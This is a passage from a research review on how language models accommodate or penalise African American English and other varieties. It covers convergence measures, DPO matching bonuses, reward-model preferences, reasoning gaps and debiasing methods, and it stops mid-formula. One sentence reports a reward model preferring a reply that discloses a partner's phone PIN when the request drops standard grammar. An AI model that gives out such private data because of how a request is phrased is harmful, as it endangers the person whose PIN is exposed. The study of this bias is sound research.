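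Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests for things like advice, explanations and small talk, and used rules to rewrite each one in six varieties: British English, Australian English, AAE, Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish), Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English. They also made informal and formal versions in Standard English. In one AAE request, the user mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", where the SAE version has "keeps". The British and Australian versions differ from SAE mainly in spelling.

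### Measuring whether replies match the user

The first measure, the convergence ratio, compares replies to a dialect request with replies to the same request in SAE. Let D be the density of a variety's features in a text, meaning the share of places where a feature could appear that actually have it. For a variety v:

CR = [D(replies to v) − D(replies to SAE)] / [D(requests in v) − D(requests in SAE)]

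Suppose AAE features appear in 40% of the possible places in the AAE requests and in none of them in the SAE requests. If the density is 3% in replies to the AAE requests and 1% in replies to the SAE requests, the ratio is (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.40, or 0.05. The ratio would be 1 if the replies differed as much as the requests do, and 0 if they didn't differ.

The measure excludes quotations and any run of four tokens that also occurs in the request, so repeating the user's words does not count. There were too few places to calculate a density for spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, so the researchers counted features per 100 words instead. They also left out some well-known AAE features, including the missing "-s" in "who keep", because their detectors flagged them too often in standard text.

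### What happened to the replies

The table shows the results for OLMo-2-7B. Kou and colleagues prompted the base model in three ways: to continue the user's text, to answer in the chat format that the later versions use, and to continue a transcript between a user and a helpful assistant.

| Version of OLMo-2-7B | British spelling | AAE | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, continuing the text | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
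| Base, chat format | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.055 |
| Base, transcript | 0.171 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| After SFT | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| After DPO | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Matching of British spelling falls by about two thirds, from 0.171 to 0.058, with slightly more than half of the drop at the DPO stage. Matching of AAE starts at 0.022 at most and falls to almost nothing. But in the transcript format the base model already hardly matched AAE, so whether post-training removed anything depends on how one prompts the base model.

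The low starting point for AAE may also come from the artificial requests. When Kou and colleagues used 225 real AAE tweets with human translations into SAE, the base model's ratio was 0.080 when it continued the text and 0.150 in the chat format, but only 0.003 in the transcript format. After DPO, the ratio was 0.009. With authentic text and the right prompt, the base model matched AAE nearly as much as British spelling, and post-training removed a larger share of that matching.

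Informal Standard English showed the same pattern in the chat format, with the ratio falling from 0.413 in the base model to 0.039 after SFT and 0.009 after DPO. Formal requests continued to get more formal replies, with a ratio of 0.141 after DPO. The model therefore still responds to style, but post-training mostly stops it from matching language that departs from standard, careful English.

The DPO stage made models match informal writing less in all ten lineages and British spelling less in nine. Similarly, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models generally adapt to a conversation less than pretrained ones. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, compared sixteen Llama and Gemma models on their reuse of a partner's grammar. The instruction-tuned versions shared more grammar with unrelated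 text, and seeing the real partner's words increased the overlap less, so they seem to have a default style that overlaps a little with everyone's.

Commercial chatbots are less uniform. Kou and colleagues tested five, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found ratios of 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling but no more than 0.009 for AAE. British users therefore get some accommodation that AAE speakers do not. The same chatbots often answered Nigerian Pidgin in Pidgin, with ratios of 0.116 to 0.502. Pidgin is stigmatised too, so stigma alone can't explain the treatment of AAE. Perhaps Pidgin is different enough from English that the chatbots treat it as another language.

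### An order that was there from the start

Before running the experiment, Kou and colleagues ranked the six varieties by prestige, using earlier studies of people's attitudes. British English ranked first, Australian English second, and the other four tied for last. In OLMo-2-7B, the rank correlation between prestige and convergence (how much the model matched its users) was 0.778 in the base model and 0.845 after DPO. Post-training reduced convergence overall, but the base model already tended to converge more with higher-prestige varieties.

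These correlations show only that the two varieties marked by spelling ranked above the four marked mostly by grammar and vocabulary. With six varieties and a four-way tie at the bottom, the highest possible value is 0.845, and the value is 0.778 if Australian English ranks above British.

A model could easily learn that order from web text without learning which varieties are prestigious. British spelling is common online, and a page that contains "colour" will probably also contain "favourite". AAE is rare in the corpora that Deas and colleagues audited, and much of it is lyrics or imitation. A base model therefore has far more evidence that British spelling continues through a text than that AAE does.

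Post-training also left the models able to write AAE, but they used few of its features unless the prompt named the dialect. When the prompt said that the user wrote in AAE and asked for a reply in AAE, OLMo-2-7B after DPO used AAE features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. Tülu-3-8B reached 59% and OLMo-3-7B 41%. A vaguer instruction to match the user's style and register barely raised the ratio for AAE, from 0.001 to 0.003, but raised the ratio for British spelling from 0.058 to 0.104.

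### The matching bonus

If a model almost never answers in AAE, its replies can't show whether the last stage of training made AAE a little more or less likely. Kou and colleagues therefore took pairs of replies with the same content, one standard and one with the features of the user's variety, and calculated how each training stage had changed their probabilities. For a request x and a reply y, the change per token is

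r(x, y) = [log P(y|x) after the stage − log P(y|x) before it] / length of y

Let x_v be the request in the variety and x_s the same request in SAE, and let y_v and y_s be the matching and standard replies. The matching bonus is

MB = [r(x_v, y_v) − r(x_v, y_s)] − [r(x_s, y_v) − r(x_s, y_s)]

The first bracket measures how much training helped the dialect reply relative to the standard one when the user wrote in dialect. The second makes the same comparison when the user wrote in SAE. Subtracting the second removes any effect that applies to all users, such as a general shift away from dialect. The following numbers are invented.

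| Request | Change for the AAE reply | Change for the SAE reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In AAE | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| In SAE | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.05 |

Here training made the AAE reply less likely for both users, especially the one who wrote in AAE. The matching bonus is −0.07 − (−0.05) = −0.02.

The actual figure for AAE at the DPO stage of OLMo-2-7B was −0.018 per token, which is small but adds up over a reply. If training halved the odds of a 100-token AAE reply relative to its standard version for the SAE user, it would cut them to about a twelfth of their earlier value for the AAE user. This difference isn't visible in the replies because the AAE version was already so unlikely.

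The bonus was negative for AAE in nine of the ten lineages and for Singlish in six. For British and Australian spelling, it was not detectably negative in nine. Kou and colleagues then compared the two spelling varieties with AAE and Singlish for the same request, adjusting for each reply's length and its probability under the model before DPO. After this adjustment, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten lineages. The gap ranged from 0.009 to 0.047 per token and averaged 0.020 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.027).

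"Favoured" mostly means that spelling was not penalised. In OLMo-2-7B, the bonus for British spelling was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet the same DPO stage halved how often the model matched British spelling, which one would not expect from a bonus of zero. The two measures can differ because the bonus is measured on fixed replies based on what the earlier version wrote, while the convergence ratio is measured on whatever the new version writes. The bonus is therefore evidence about what training rewarded, but it does not reliably predict how the model will behave.

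### How firm the result is

Kou and colleagues registered their predictions and main analyses before the experiment. They later added the comparison that came out positive in all ten lineages, and fitted it to each lineage separately after seeing the results for the largest models. The registered analysis gave a positive effect of prestige in nine lineages, but the effect was statistically clear in only two. The average effect over all the lineages was 0.006, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.041.

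The registered analysis treats the four varieties as a sample from a wider population and estimates whether prestige matters in general, which is nearly impossible with so few. The later analysis tests only whether these two spelling varieties did better than these two dialects. The evidence that they did is good, but it doesn't show that prestige is the reason, since spelling differs from dialect grammar in many other ways. Kou and colleagues point out that Singlish particles are vocabulary, not grammar, yet had the opposite sign from British spelling in seven lineages. In their published averages for the two varieties, however, the signs differ in only four lineages.

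Without the adjustment for how likely each reply was before DPO, the result reverses in OLMo-2-32B, where DPO favoured matching every variety, Singlish most of all. DPO raised the probability of replies that had been unlikely in that model, and dialect replies were among the least likely. The unadjusted figure describes what training did to those replies, while the adjusted figure estimates what it would have done if they had all started out equally likely. The adjusted figure is more useful for studying the cause but further from what users would experience.

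The researchers had registered a prediction that the gap between how much replies matched prestigious and stigmatised varieties would widen at the preference stage, but it narrowed in all ten lineages. The selective update is also not specific to DPO. In the two smallest OLMo 2 models, the unadjusted gap was larger at the SFT stage (0.035 and 0.032) than at the DPO stage (0.004 and 0.014), and reinforcement learning added little.

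### Where the preference could come from

The preference data contain few examples that could teach this directly. The detectors flagged 0.81% of the prompts in the preference data for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% in the data for Tülu 3, and many of those were false alarms. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, experts checked a sample of 13 AAE detections and confirmed only 3. Kou and colleagues estimate from this that about 0.12% of users' opening messages contain one of the AAE features they checked. When a prompt in the OLMo data seemed to contain AAE, the chosen and rejected replies had the same density of AAE features in 87% of pairs.

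DPO must therefore have generalised from something else, possibly a broad preference for polished, standard prose among the people and models that judge replies. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models for this preference, using 1,843 prompts with paired replies and rule-based translations of these into AAE. All 17 models scored the standard replies higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations.

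Part of that gap may come from the translations, which AAE speakers rated as only moderately natural. On 2,365 human-written AAE texts paired with standard versions, six reward models scored the standard text higher, nine scored the AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. But these were mostly social media posts without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also found that the difference in scores varied with the task and the model, and that AAE words scored higher than SAE words in isolation.

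Mire and colleagues then varied the dialect of the prompt. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 reward models still scored a Standard English reply above an AAE one. This would explain why training pushes replies towards Standard English, but not the negative matching bonus, which requires a larger penalty on AAE replies when the user writes in AAE. In all 12 separately trained reward models, the penalty was slightly smaller after an AAE prompt, although the published figures are scaled by the spread of the scores and so are only roughly comparable.

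Mire and colleagues scored the other five, all DPO models, by how much training had raised the probability of each reply. Kou and colleagues used nearly the same measure, and one model, the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2, appears in both studies. Its penalty for AAE replies was 0.45 after an AAE prompt and 0.40 after a standard one, so the studies agree here. The extra penalty may come more from DPO's effect on a model that already links the user's dialect with the reply's than from the judgements in the data, but nobody has tested this.

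Errors in reward models can also affect what a reply contains. In one example from Mire and colleagues, a reward model correctly preferred a refusal when a request for a partner's phone PIN was written in standard English, but preferred a reply that gave the PIN when the request left out "is" and the possessive "'s".

Earlier work had suggested that SFT, not only preference tuning, affects varieties of English differently. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, gave models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The base models identified the word about 5% to 8% of the time, and their accuracy differed by about one percentage point across transcripts from American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. SFT raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points on American transcripts, 20 on Nigerian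 ones and 15 on Indian ones. After post-training, the gap was up to 17.1 points, and preference tuning had changed it little.

Results improved for all speakers, and most for the American speakers. But as in the hiring study, the base models may have shown little gap only because they did the task so badly.

### Preference data that reward matching

Kou and colleagues also tested whether different preference data would change the outcome. They repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B on 120,000 of its usual pairs, plus extra pairs in which the chosen reply was an AAE or Singlish version of the rejected one. Adding up to 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect. With 60,000 extra pairs, a third of the total, the model began to match users even on dialect features that were not in those pairs. But it also used dialect in replies to people who had written in SAE, and in some runs it used several times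 as many Singlish features as the user had.

Their remedy, which they call calibrated accommodation pairs, adds two kinds of restraint. They make two dialect versions of the model's own reply to the SAE version of a request. One uses dialect features about as often as the user's message does, as far as the text allows, and the other uses them in every sentence. The training data contain three kinds of pair, in a ratio of 2:1:1.

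| User writes in | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | What the pair discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE or Singlish | Dialect at the user's level | Standard | Ignoring the user's dialect |
| AAE or Singlish | Dialect at the user's level | Dialect in every sentence | Exaggerating it |
| SAE | Standard | Dialect in every sentence | Imposing dialect on others |

The pairs in the first and third rows reward opposite choices depending on how the user writes, which ordinary preference pairs do not. This contrast seems to matter, because the gain almost disappeared when the researchers removed the third kind of pair. Supervised fine-tuning on the matching replies, without any rejected ones, also did not work.

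The table compares the calibrated pairs with the earlier one-sided pairs and with a control that added only standard replies.

| Measure on OLMo-2-1B | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on features not trained | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| AAE features, relative to the user's | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Singlish features, relative to the user's | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
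| Dialect features per 100 words, SAE users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| The same, when asked for Standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The calibrated pairs produced more matching than the one-sided pairs and almost no imposed dialect, without measurably worsening instruction following. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because the researchers had built the one-sided pairs with an older method. One-sided pairs built with the new method raised convergence by 0.201 over the control, slightly more than the 0.173 for calibrated pairs, but only because the model trained on them used more than ten times as many Singlish features as the user.

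The method met two of the five criteria that the researchers had set in advance. AAE replies had 17% of the user's density, no better than with one-sided pairs. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the calibrated pairs raised convergence by 0.017, below the minimum of 0.02 and the 0.154 from one-sided pairs. So far this is a promising result on one very small model.

### Whether speakers want replies in their own variety

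Many AAE speakers may prefer a model that answers them in Standard American English (SAE). *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky et al., 2025) studied 498 AAE speakers who answered hard questions about short videos, with suggestions from a simulated assistant that wrote in either AAE or SAE. They accepted more suggestions from the SAE assistant, trusted it more and were more likely to prefer it.

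In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for text with 12 AAE-speaking students. The standard chatbot scored best on every quality, and ratings fell as the amount of dialect increased. In speech, eight raters preferred chatbots with an African American voice, especially when the wording was standard or only lightly AAE. Both groups were small, and the heaviest AAE versions relied on respelled words. Raters also said that most of the models sounded like a young man instead of the intended middle-aged woman, so some of the dislike may be for bad imitation rather than for AAE.

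A lighter form of the user's dialect may be an alternative to matching it fully or avoiding it. *DialectLLM* (2026) had native speakers of six other varieties choose between replies in the style of a user and replies with lighter dialect meant for an assistant. They preferred the lighter version in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the variety, and often described the user-style replies as too informal for an assistant.

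Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans what they would want in seven situations. Most wanted either standard English or an option to switch. They leaned towards standard English for email and other formal uses, and were more open to automatic matching in text messages. The model trained on the calibrated pairs fails to meet their main preference, because it kept using dialect after a request for Standard English. The ordinary post-trained models come closer, since they default to standard English and can write AAE on request, but users have to think to ask.

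## Whether dialect gaps come from a persona or from unfamiliar text

Models make more mistakes on questions in AAE. This is a more serious problem than replying only in standard English, because a chatbot that does that can still give AAE speakers good advice. The mistakes could arise without a persona. A model sees little AAE in training, so it predicts the dialect poorly and sometimes misunderstands questions written in it.

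AAE is scarce in pretraining corpora, which fits the unfamiliar-text explanation, as does research on other languages. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) summarises Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen's 2023 study of dialects in 13 languages. The amount of training data affected how well models handled a dialect, and models did better on dialects whose vocabulary was closer to that of the prestige variety. They also did better on the dialects of richer populations, which could reflect either more text online or higher status.

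Training experiments support the unfamiliar-text explanation more directly. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) reports that further pretraining on text with randomly altered characters improved models' performance on dialects, and was the best method tested in six of nine combinations of language and task. The random changes contain no information about dialect speakers, so the models cannot have improved by learning more about the speakers. *DiaLLM* (2026) adapted three model families to varieties of English and found that benchmark scores depended mainly on further pretraining and SFT. Preference tuning hardly changed the scores, although it visibly changed how the models wrote.

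### Reasoning questions in two dialects

Much of the evidence on reasoning comes from ReDial, a set of 1,216 paired questions on programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite SAE questions from seven existing benchmarks in AAE. The speakers checked one another's work for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAE checked that no essential information had changed. Both versions have the same correct answer, so a gap in accuracy cannot be useful adaptation to the user.

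All 13 models did worse on the AAE questions, and only the smallest Llama's drop could be due to chance. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. GPT-4o had one of the largest drops, from 83.2% to 71.6%, but about four fifths of that drop came from the planning questions, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o got 66.2% of the AAE planning questions right and its overall gap shrank from 11.6 points to 4.3, so it could evidently understand many of the questions it had been getting wrong.

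Yang repeated the test on newer models after correcting errors in ReDial, such as a programming question that asked for a "python_function" where the original said "sequence". All eight models still did worse on AAE, with or without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 91.1% of the SAE questions correctly and 88.0% of the AAE ones, so it gave about a third more wrong answers on AAE. The gap for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 4.4 points, close to the 4.9 that Lin and colleagues had found, so errors in the original data probably don't explain the gap.

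### Tokens

Yang then looked for the source of the gap at each stage of a model's development, starting with the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. A tokeniser might keep "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three. Across seven tokenisers, AAE tweets needed about seven more tokens per 100 words than their SAE translations.

Token count is a poor guide to how hard a dialect is for a model. In a second set of texts, which rule-based software had converted from SAE, the Indian and Singaporean English versions used fewer tokens than the SAE originals. But their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text, was four to five times that of the originals. The perplexity of the AAE versions was about three times that of the originals.

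Yang tested the tokeniser's role by making nine instruction-tuned models process the ReDial questions one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall, so the way a tokeniser splits AAE when a model answers is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. But the models had learned from ordinary tokens, so the test cannot show whether the tokeniser made AAE harder to learn.

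Splitting text into characters also makes SAE unfamiliar. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *Broken Tokens?*, found that on text split this way, Llama 3.1 8B kept only 79% of its usual performance and OLMo 2 7B kept 62%. The test therefore addresses a narrow claim about tokens and leaves open whether dialect gaps come from unfamiliar text more broadly.

Another of their results suggests that the persona and unfamiliar-text explanations overlap in base models. Both base and post-trained models treated the split text as misspelt. The base models then produced misspellings, while the post-trained models answered fluently, mostly because SFT had trained them to treat the instruction and the reply as separate turns. A base model also uses odd spelling as evidence about the kind of document it is continuing, so unfamiliar text can change which writer the model simulates.

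### What the gradients measure

To support a claim about pretraining, Yang calculated gradients for the ReDial questions in nine base models. A gradient measures how a small change in each of a model's weights would affect its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, so it determines how the model would learn from a document. Yang compared the gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

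| Compared with an SAE question | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE question | 0.57 |
| The same question with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same question with 5% of characters inserted | 0.47 |
| The same question with 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| The same question in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same question with random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same question with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

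The AAE version of a question was less similar to the SAE original than an unrelated SAE question was. Yang takes this to mean that dialect is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text.

The loss depends on the exact wording, so that conclusion does not follow. A document containing "gon'" trains a model to predict "gon'", while its SAE version trains it to predict "going to". Two unrelated SAE questions share grammar, spelling and often the stock phrases of a benchmark, all of which affect the gradient.

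Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), whose method Yang used, divide a gradient into parts in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. One part is common to all documents, one comes from meaning and one from surface form. A simplified version of their idea shows what the comparison measures. Let c, m and f be the shares of a gradient that come from what all the questions have in common, from the meaning of the particular question and from the form that texts in one dialect share. If these parts are independent and equally large in every document, then

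similarity of two unrelated SAE questions = c + f

similarity of one question in SAE and AAE = c + m

The difference between Yang's averages is f − m = 0.57 − 0.35 = 0.22. On these assumptions, shared form affects the gradient more than shared meaning does. The result does not show that AAE is unusual in this respect, because text with any kind of character noise also fell below the baseline, even when only one character in twenty was swapped.

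Yang included the noise to test whether any altered text would have this effect, and the noise did. AAE diverged more than swaps and insertions but less than changes in capitals, which are not a dialect. Kazdan and colleagues had already found that, in weaker models, translations and changes in capitals could score at or below unrelated documents on gradient similarity. In more capable models, texts with the same meaning had more similar gradients. Yang's largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the best current models.

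Yang does not report two comparisons that would make the test much more informative. The first would compare each SAE question with a paraphrase in SAE, to measure how much any rewording changes the gradient. The second would pair an SAE question with an unrelated AAE one, for which the simplified formula gives c alone. If matched pairs scored well above the unrelated pairs, the model would be learning something common to both dialects.

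Gradient similarity also hardly predicted mistakes. It averaged 0.348 when a model answered both versions correctly and 0.354 when it got at least one wrong. The loss is better evidence for the unfamiliarity account. It was about 0.56 higher per token for AAE, so the models gave a typical AAE token a probability about 1.75 times lower.

### Reward scores

Yang also gave ten reward models each question in both dialects, followed by the same correct answer. Five scored the SAE version higher, three the AAE version, and two showed no clear difference. Average scores were higher for SAE in programming and for AAE in logic and planning.

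These differences are weak evidence of what preference tuning would teach, because preference tuning compares replies to the same question. If a reward model adds half a point whenever a question is in Standard American English, both replies gain half a point and their ranking stays the same. Mire and colleagues' tests are more relevant because they varied the dialect of the reply.

Another test used single tokens as complete answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than tokens found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate". Neither is a sensible answer, so the result mainly shows that a reward model's score for a word depends on its context. Yang concludes that a "dialect tax" accumulates at every stage. There is good evidence that base models predict AAE less well,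 but much weaker evidence that reward models add to the accuracy gap.

### Surprise and misunderstanding

If AAE lowers accuracy only because it is unfamiliar to the model, equally unfamiliar SAE should lower it as much. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding typos to the SAE questions until their perplexity exceeded that of the AAE versions. The two larger models they tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium, did worse on AAE than on the misspelt SAE. The smaller Phi-3 Mini did not show this pattern.

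Yang found a similar difference. AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, compared with at most 1.2 for the character noise. Dropping 15% of characters roughly doubled the perplexity of the questions, while AAE raised it by about 65%, so the less predictable text lowered accuracy less. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) still reports that realistic typos consistently lower performance, especially on reasoning and on tasks where the model writes its own answer.

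These comparisons rule out a simple version of the unfamiliarity account, in which average surprise determines the error rate, but the model could still be misunderstanding the dialect. A model can often recover a misspelt word from its context, but it may misinterpret an AAE phrase even when every word in it is common. For example, one annotator used "wrap it up" to replace an instruction to encode an answer.

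*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of Québec French, also suggests that perplexity is a poor measure of how well a model has learned a dialect. It found that a model could improve its perplexity by training on predictable standard text without learning the dialect. Matching two texts on perplexity therefore doesn't make them equally easy for a model to understand.

The errors that Lin and colleagues describe look like misunderstandings. GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and missed the instruction to use that name. It also had trouble with double negatives such as "He don't take no breaks" in logic questions and with unfamiliar comparisons in mathematics questions. Its accuracy fell more on questions with more of the words most distinctive of the AAE versions, though the correlation was modest (−0.32). Using rules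 to add AAE grammar to SAE questions also lowered accuracy, but less than the human rewrites did. Some of that extra loss could come from human rewrites that made a question vaguer for any reader.

Outside reasoning tests, a worse reply is harder to attribute to misunderstanding. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 models writing requests that a language model had translated from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency. The replies repeated few of the requests' spelling and grammar mistakes but tended to match their organisation and vocabulary. Simple vocabulary is familiar to a model, so this looks more like adapting to the writer. Improving one aspect of a request's fluency by one point out of four raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, compared with about 0.21 for using a model ten times larger. But one of the strongest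 influences on quality was how well the request developed its ideas, and people would also give worse answers to a vague request.

### What unfamiliar text does not explain

Unfamiliarity can explain wrong answers and higher uncertainty, but it cannot easily explain why models associate AAE with laziness and with work as a cook or guard, since a misunderstood tweet is not evidence of either. Hofmann and colleagues' controls with noise and other dialects, and their results for larger models, also count against this explanation.

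Some differences appear even when the prompt contains no dialect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus the same exam questions with different biographies of the user, and its accuracy and refusals changed with the biography. In the German study by Bui and colleagues, the labels that increased bias were also written in ordinary English, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect".

None of this shows that an inferred identity causes the errors on ReDial. Tonneau and colleagues found that AAE changed answers quite differently from other cues that a user is Black, so a result with biographies may not apply to dialect. Researchers have traced some of the ReDial errors to particular constructions but none to a persona, so misunderstanding is currently the better-supported explanation for the reasoning gap.

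Accuracy figures alone also give the persona account little support, because the account is too flexible. *EnDive* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of reading questions was 88.3% in AAE and 91.8% in SAE. On a set of maths problems, however, GPT-4o mini did better in Indian English (92.1%) than in SAE (88.9%). A stereotype about Indians and mathematics could explain this, but a different stereotype could have explained a lower score just as easily.

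A persona effect also requires the model to detect the dialect in some way. *DialectLLM* found that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to identify varieties of English, and proposed this as a reason models serve speakers of those varieties badly. But a model may respond to a dialect it cannot name. In Yang's study, linear probes distinguished AAE from SAE in models' activations with at least 99% accuracy, though these probes, like others, might have relied only on differences in wording.

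### Observations that would separate the accounts

The two accounts make different predictions when the dialect and the difficulty of the question vary independently.

| Test | If the model misunderstands AAE | If AAE changes the persona |
|---|---|---|
| An opening remark in AAE, then the question in SAE | Almost no gap | A gap remains |
| A question in AAE from a user who mentions teaching the subject | The gap stays the same | The gap shrinks |
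| The model restates the AAE question correctly in SAE, then answers | The gap disappears | A gap can remain |
| Further pretraining on AAE by well-informed or badly informed authors | Both shrink the gap | Well-informed authors shrink it more |

The opening remark is the easiest to try. The first tenant could complain about the landlord in AAE and then ask about withholding rent in SAE. A control tenant would make an equally casual complaint in SAE, so informality could not explain a difference in the answers.

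Lin and colleagues tried something close to the restatement test. They told models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering, and accuracy on the AAE questions remained below the models' usual accuracy on SAE questions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need to check whether each restatement was accurate. An error after an inaccurate restatement would mean the model had misunderstood the question. If the restatement was accurate but the answer was wrong, researchers could give the same restatement to the model in a new conversation, without the AAE original. A better answer there would suggest that the dialect had affected something other than comprehension.

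The pretraining test is the most expensive, but it tests the source of the gap most directly. Both sets of authors must use the same AAE constructions equally often, so that the model becomes equally familiar with the dialect. The text should also avoid the subjects of the test questions, because otherwise the model could learn more accurate facts from the well-informed authors.

It would also help to know whether a model predicts that an AAE speaker will continue in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a way to measure this, using the perplexity of AAE and SAE continuations after openings in each dialect. If AAE were merely unfamiliar to the model, an AAE continuation would have about the same perplexity after either opening. Its perplexity should be lower after an AAE opening if the model had inferred something about the writer, although a few repeated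 words could also lower it slightly.

Probing the model's activations when it answers wrongly could be a more specific test. Joshi and colleagues found that their network still had the true answer available when it continued text by an untruthful author. If a persona causes an error on an AAE question, a probe should likewise find the correct answer in the activations. If the model instead misunderstood the question, the probe should find the answer to the misread question, such as the total when "half as much" is applied to the wrong person.

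## Methods aimed at the bias that remains

Ordinary post-training fails to remove covert stereotypes, but it hardly ever compares an AAE message with the same message in SAE, so other training might still remove them. Researchers have since targeted demographic bias directly by fine-tuning models, steering them or editing their activations. These methods can lower measured bias in three ways: the model may stop inferring the group, it may infer the group without letting that affect its answers, or it may only learn to pass the test used in training. Probing the activations would show whether the model still infers the group, and a different kind of test would show whether the improvement extends beyond the training task.

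### Rating two texts side by side

One such test is to show a model two texts at once. Kondapally and colleagues asked their three assistants to rate tweets for 12 traits, first with each tweet alone and then with each AAE tweet next to its SAE translation. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants is also asking it for a comparison.

The bias was measured in two main ways. The first is the average difference between paired ratings, in standard deviations. Opposite differences cancel out, so if a model rates the tweet in African American English (AAE) a point higher in one pair and a point lower in the next, the average for those two pairs is zero. The second measure, the counterfactual fairness gap, averages the size of the differences and ignores their direction. In the same example, it would be one point before scaling.

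Both measures rose for most traits when the models saw the tweets together. In DeepSeek-V3, the difference exceeded half a standard deviation for 11 of the 12 traits, up from 8, and the average effect grew by 52%. Naming the dialects increased the bias further in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini.

The gap rose along with the first measure, so the ratings themselves moved apart. A model could also rate more consistently when it sees both texts, but the smaller standard deviation would raise only the first measure. When two tweets have the same meaning, the model has little besides dialect on which to base a difference in ratings. The effect was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

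### Training for identical ratings

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Llama 3.1 8B with counterfactual fairness fine-tuning. If the model rates an SAE tweet 4 for intelligence and its AAE version 3, the fine-tuning trains it to answer 4 for both. They used the SAE ratings as the target because the original model rated SAE tweets less negatively. They trained a small set of added weights on 80% of the 2,019 pairs and kept 10% for testing. Like the calibrated accommodation pairs for replies, this training compares the dialects directly.

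When the model rated one tweet at a time, the difference between dialects shrank for half of the traits and grew for others. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. For example, the introduction lists articulateness as an improvement, but the results list it as a trait that got worse. When the model saw the tweets side by side, the bias fell for only four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and rose for the other eight, though the changes were generally smaller.

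This suggests the model learned little beyond the training task, and it had not fully learned even that. A model could match the scores and keep the stereotype by recognising AAE, associating it with low intelligence, and adding a point to compensate. Kondapally and colleagues warn of this kind of "superficial alignment", but they did not look for it in the model's activations. An instruction to rate both dialects fairly sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but its effects varied more between runs.

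The experiment used one small model and about 1,600 training pairs, so it does not show that the method would fail with more varied data. Training on job recommendations and replies as well as ratings would make it harder for a model to succeed by adjusting a single number.

### Steering towards the user's dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* addresses a different problem, models' preference for continuing AAE text in SAE. The researchers collected 17,479 AAE tweets, had Gemini translate them into SAE, and split each tweet and its translation into an opening and a continuation. They tested six post-trained models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

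The SAE continuation was more predictable for all six models, even after an AAE opening. The difference was largest for sentences with features such as multiple negation. Dialect also affected the simpler task of labelling a tweet's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. Even among tweets that kept the same label after translation into SAE and back, between 13% and 48% were labelled differently in SAE than in AAE, depending on the model.

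The paper's results suggest that most of the models adapt to AAE a little, although it concludes that they fail to. When Phi-4 had to choose between the two continuations, it picked the AAE one 21% of the time after an SAE opening and 40% after an AAE opening. Four of the other models shifted in the same direction. Some of this shift may occur because a continuation fits more smoothly with the sentence it came from, but it suggests that the dialect of the opening influences these models' choices too weakly.

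To steer a model, the researchers first averaged the difference between its activations after AAE and SAE openings, using 7,000 pairs. This gave a dialect direction v for each layer. They then looked for the layers that mattered most by adding noise to the AAE features in a sentence and restoring the original activations one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where restoration did most to bring back the preference for the AAE continuation. While the model writes, the method changes the activation h at each of these layers to

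h′ = h + βwv

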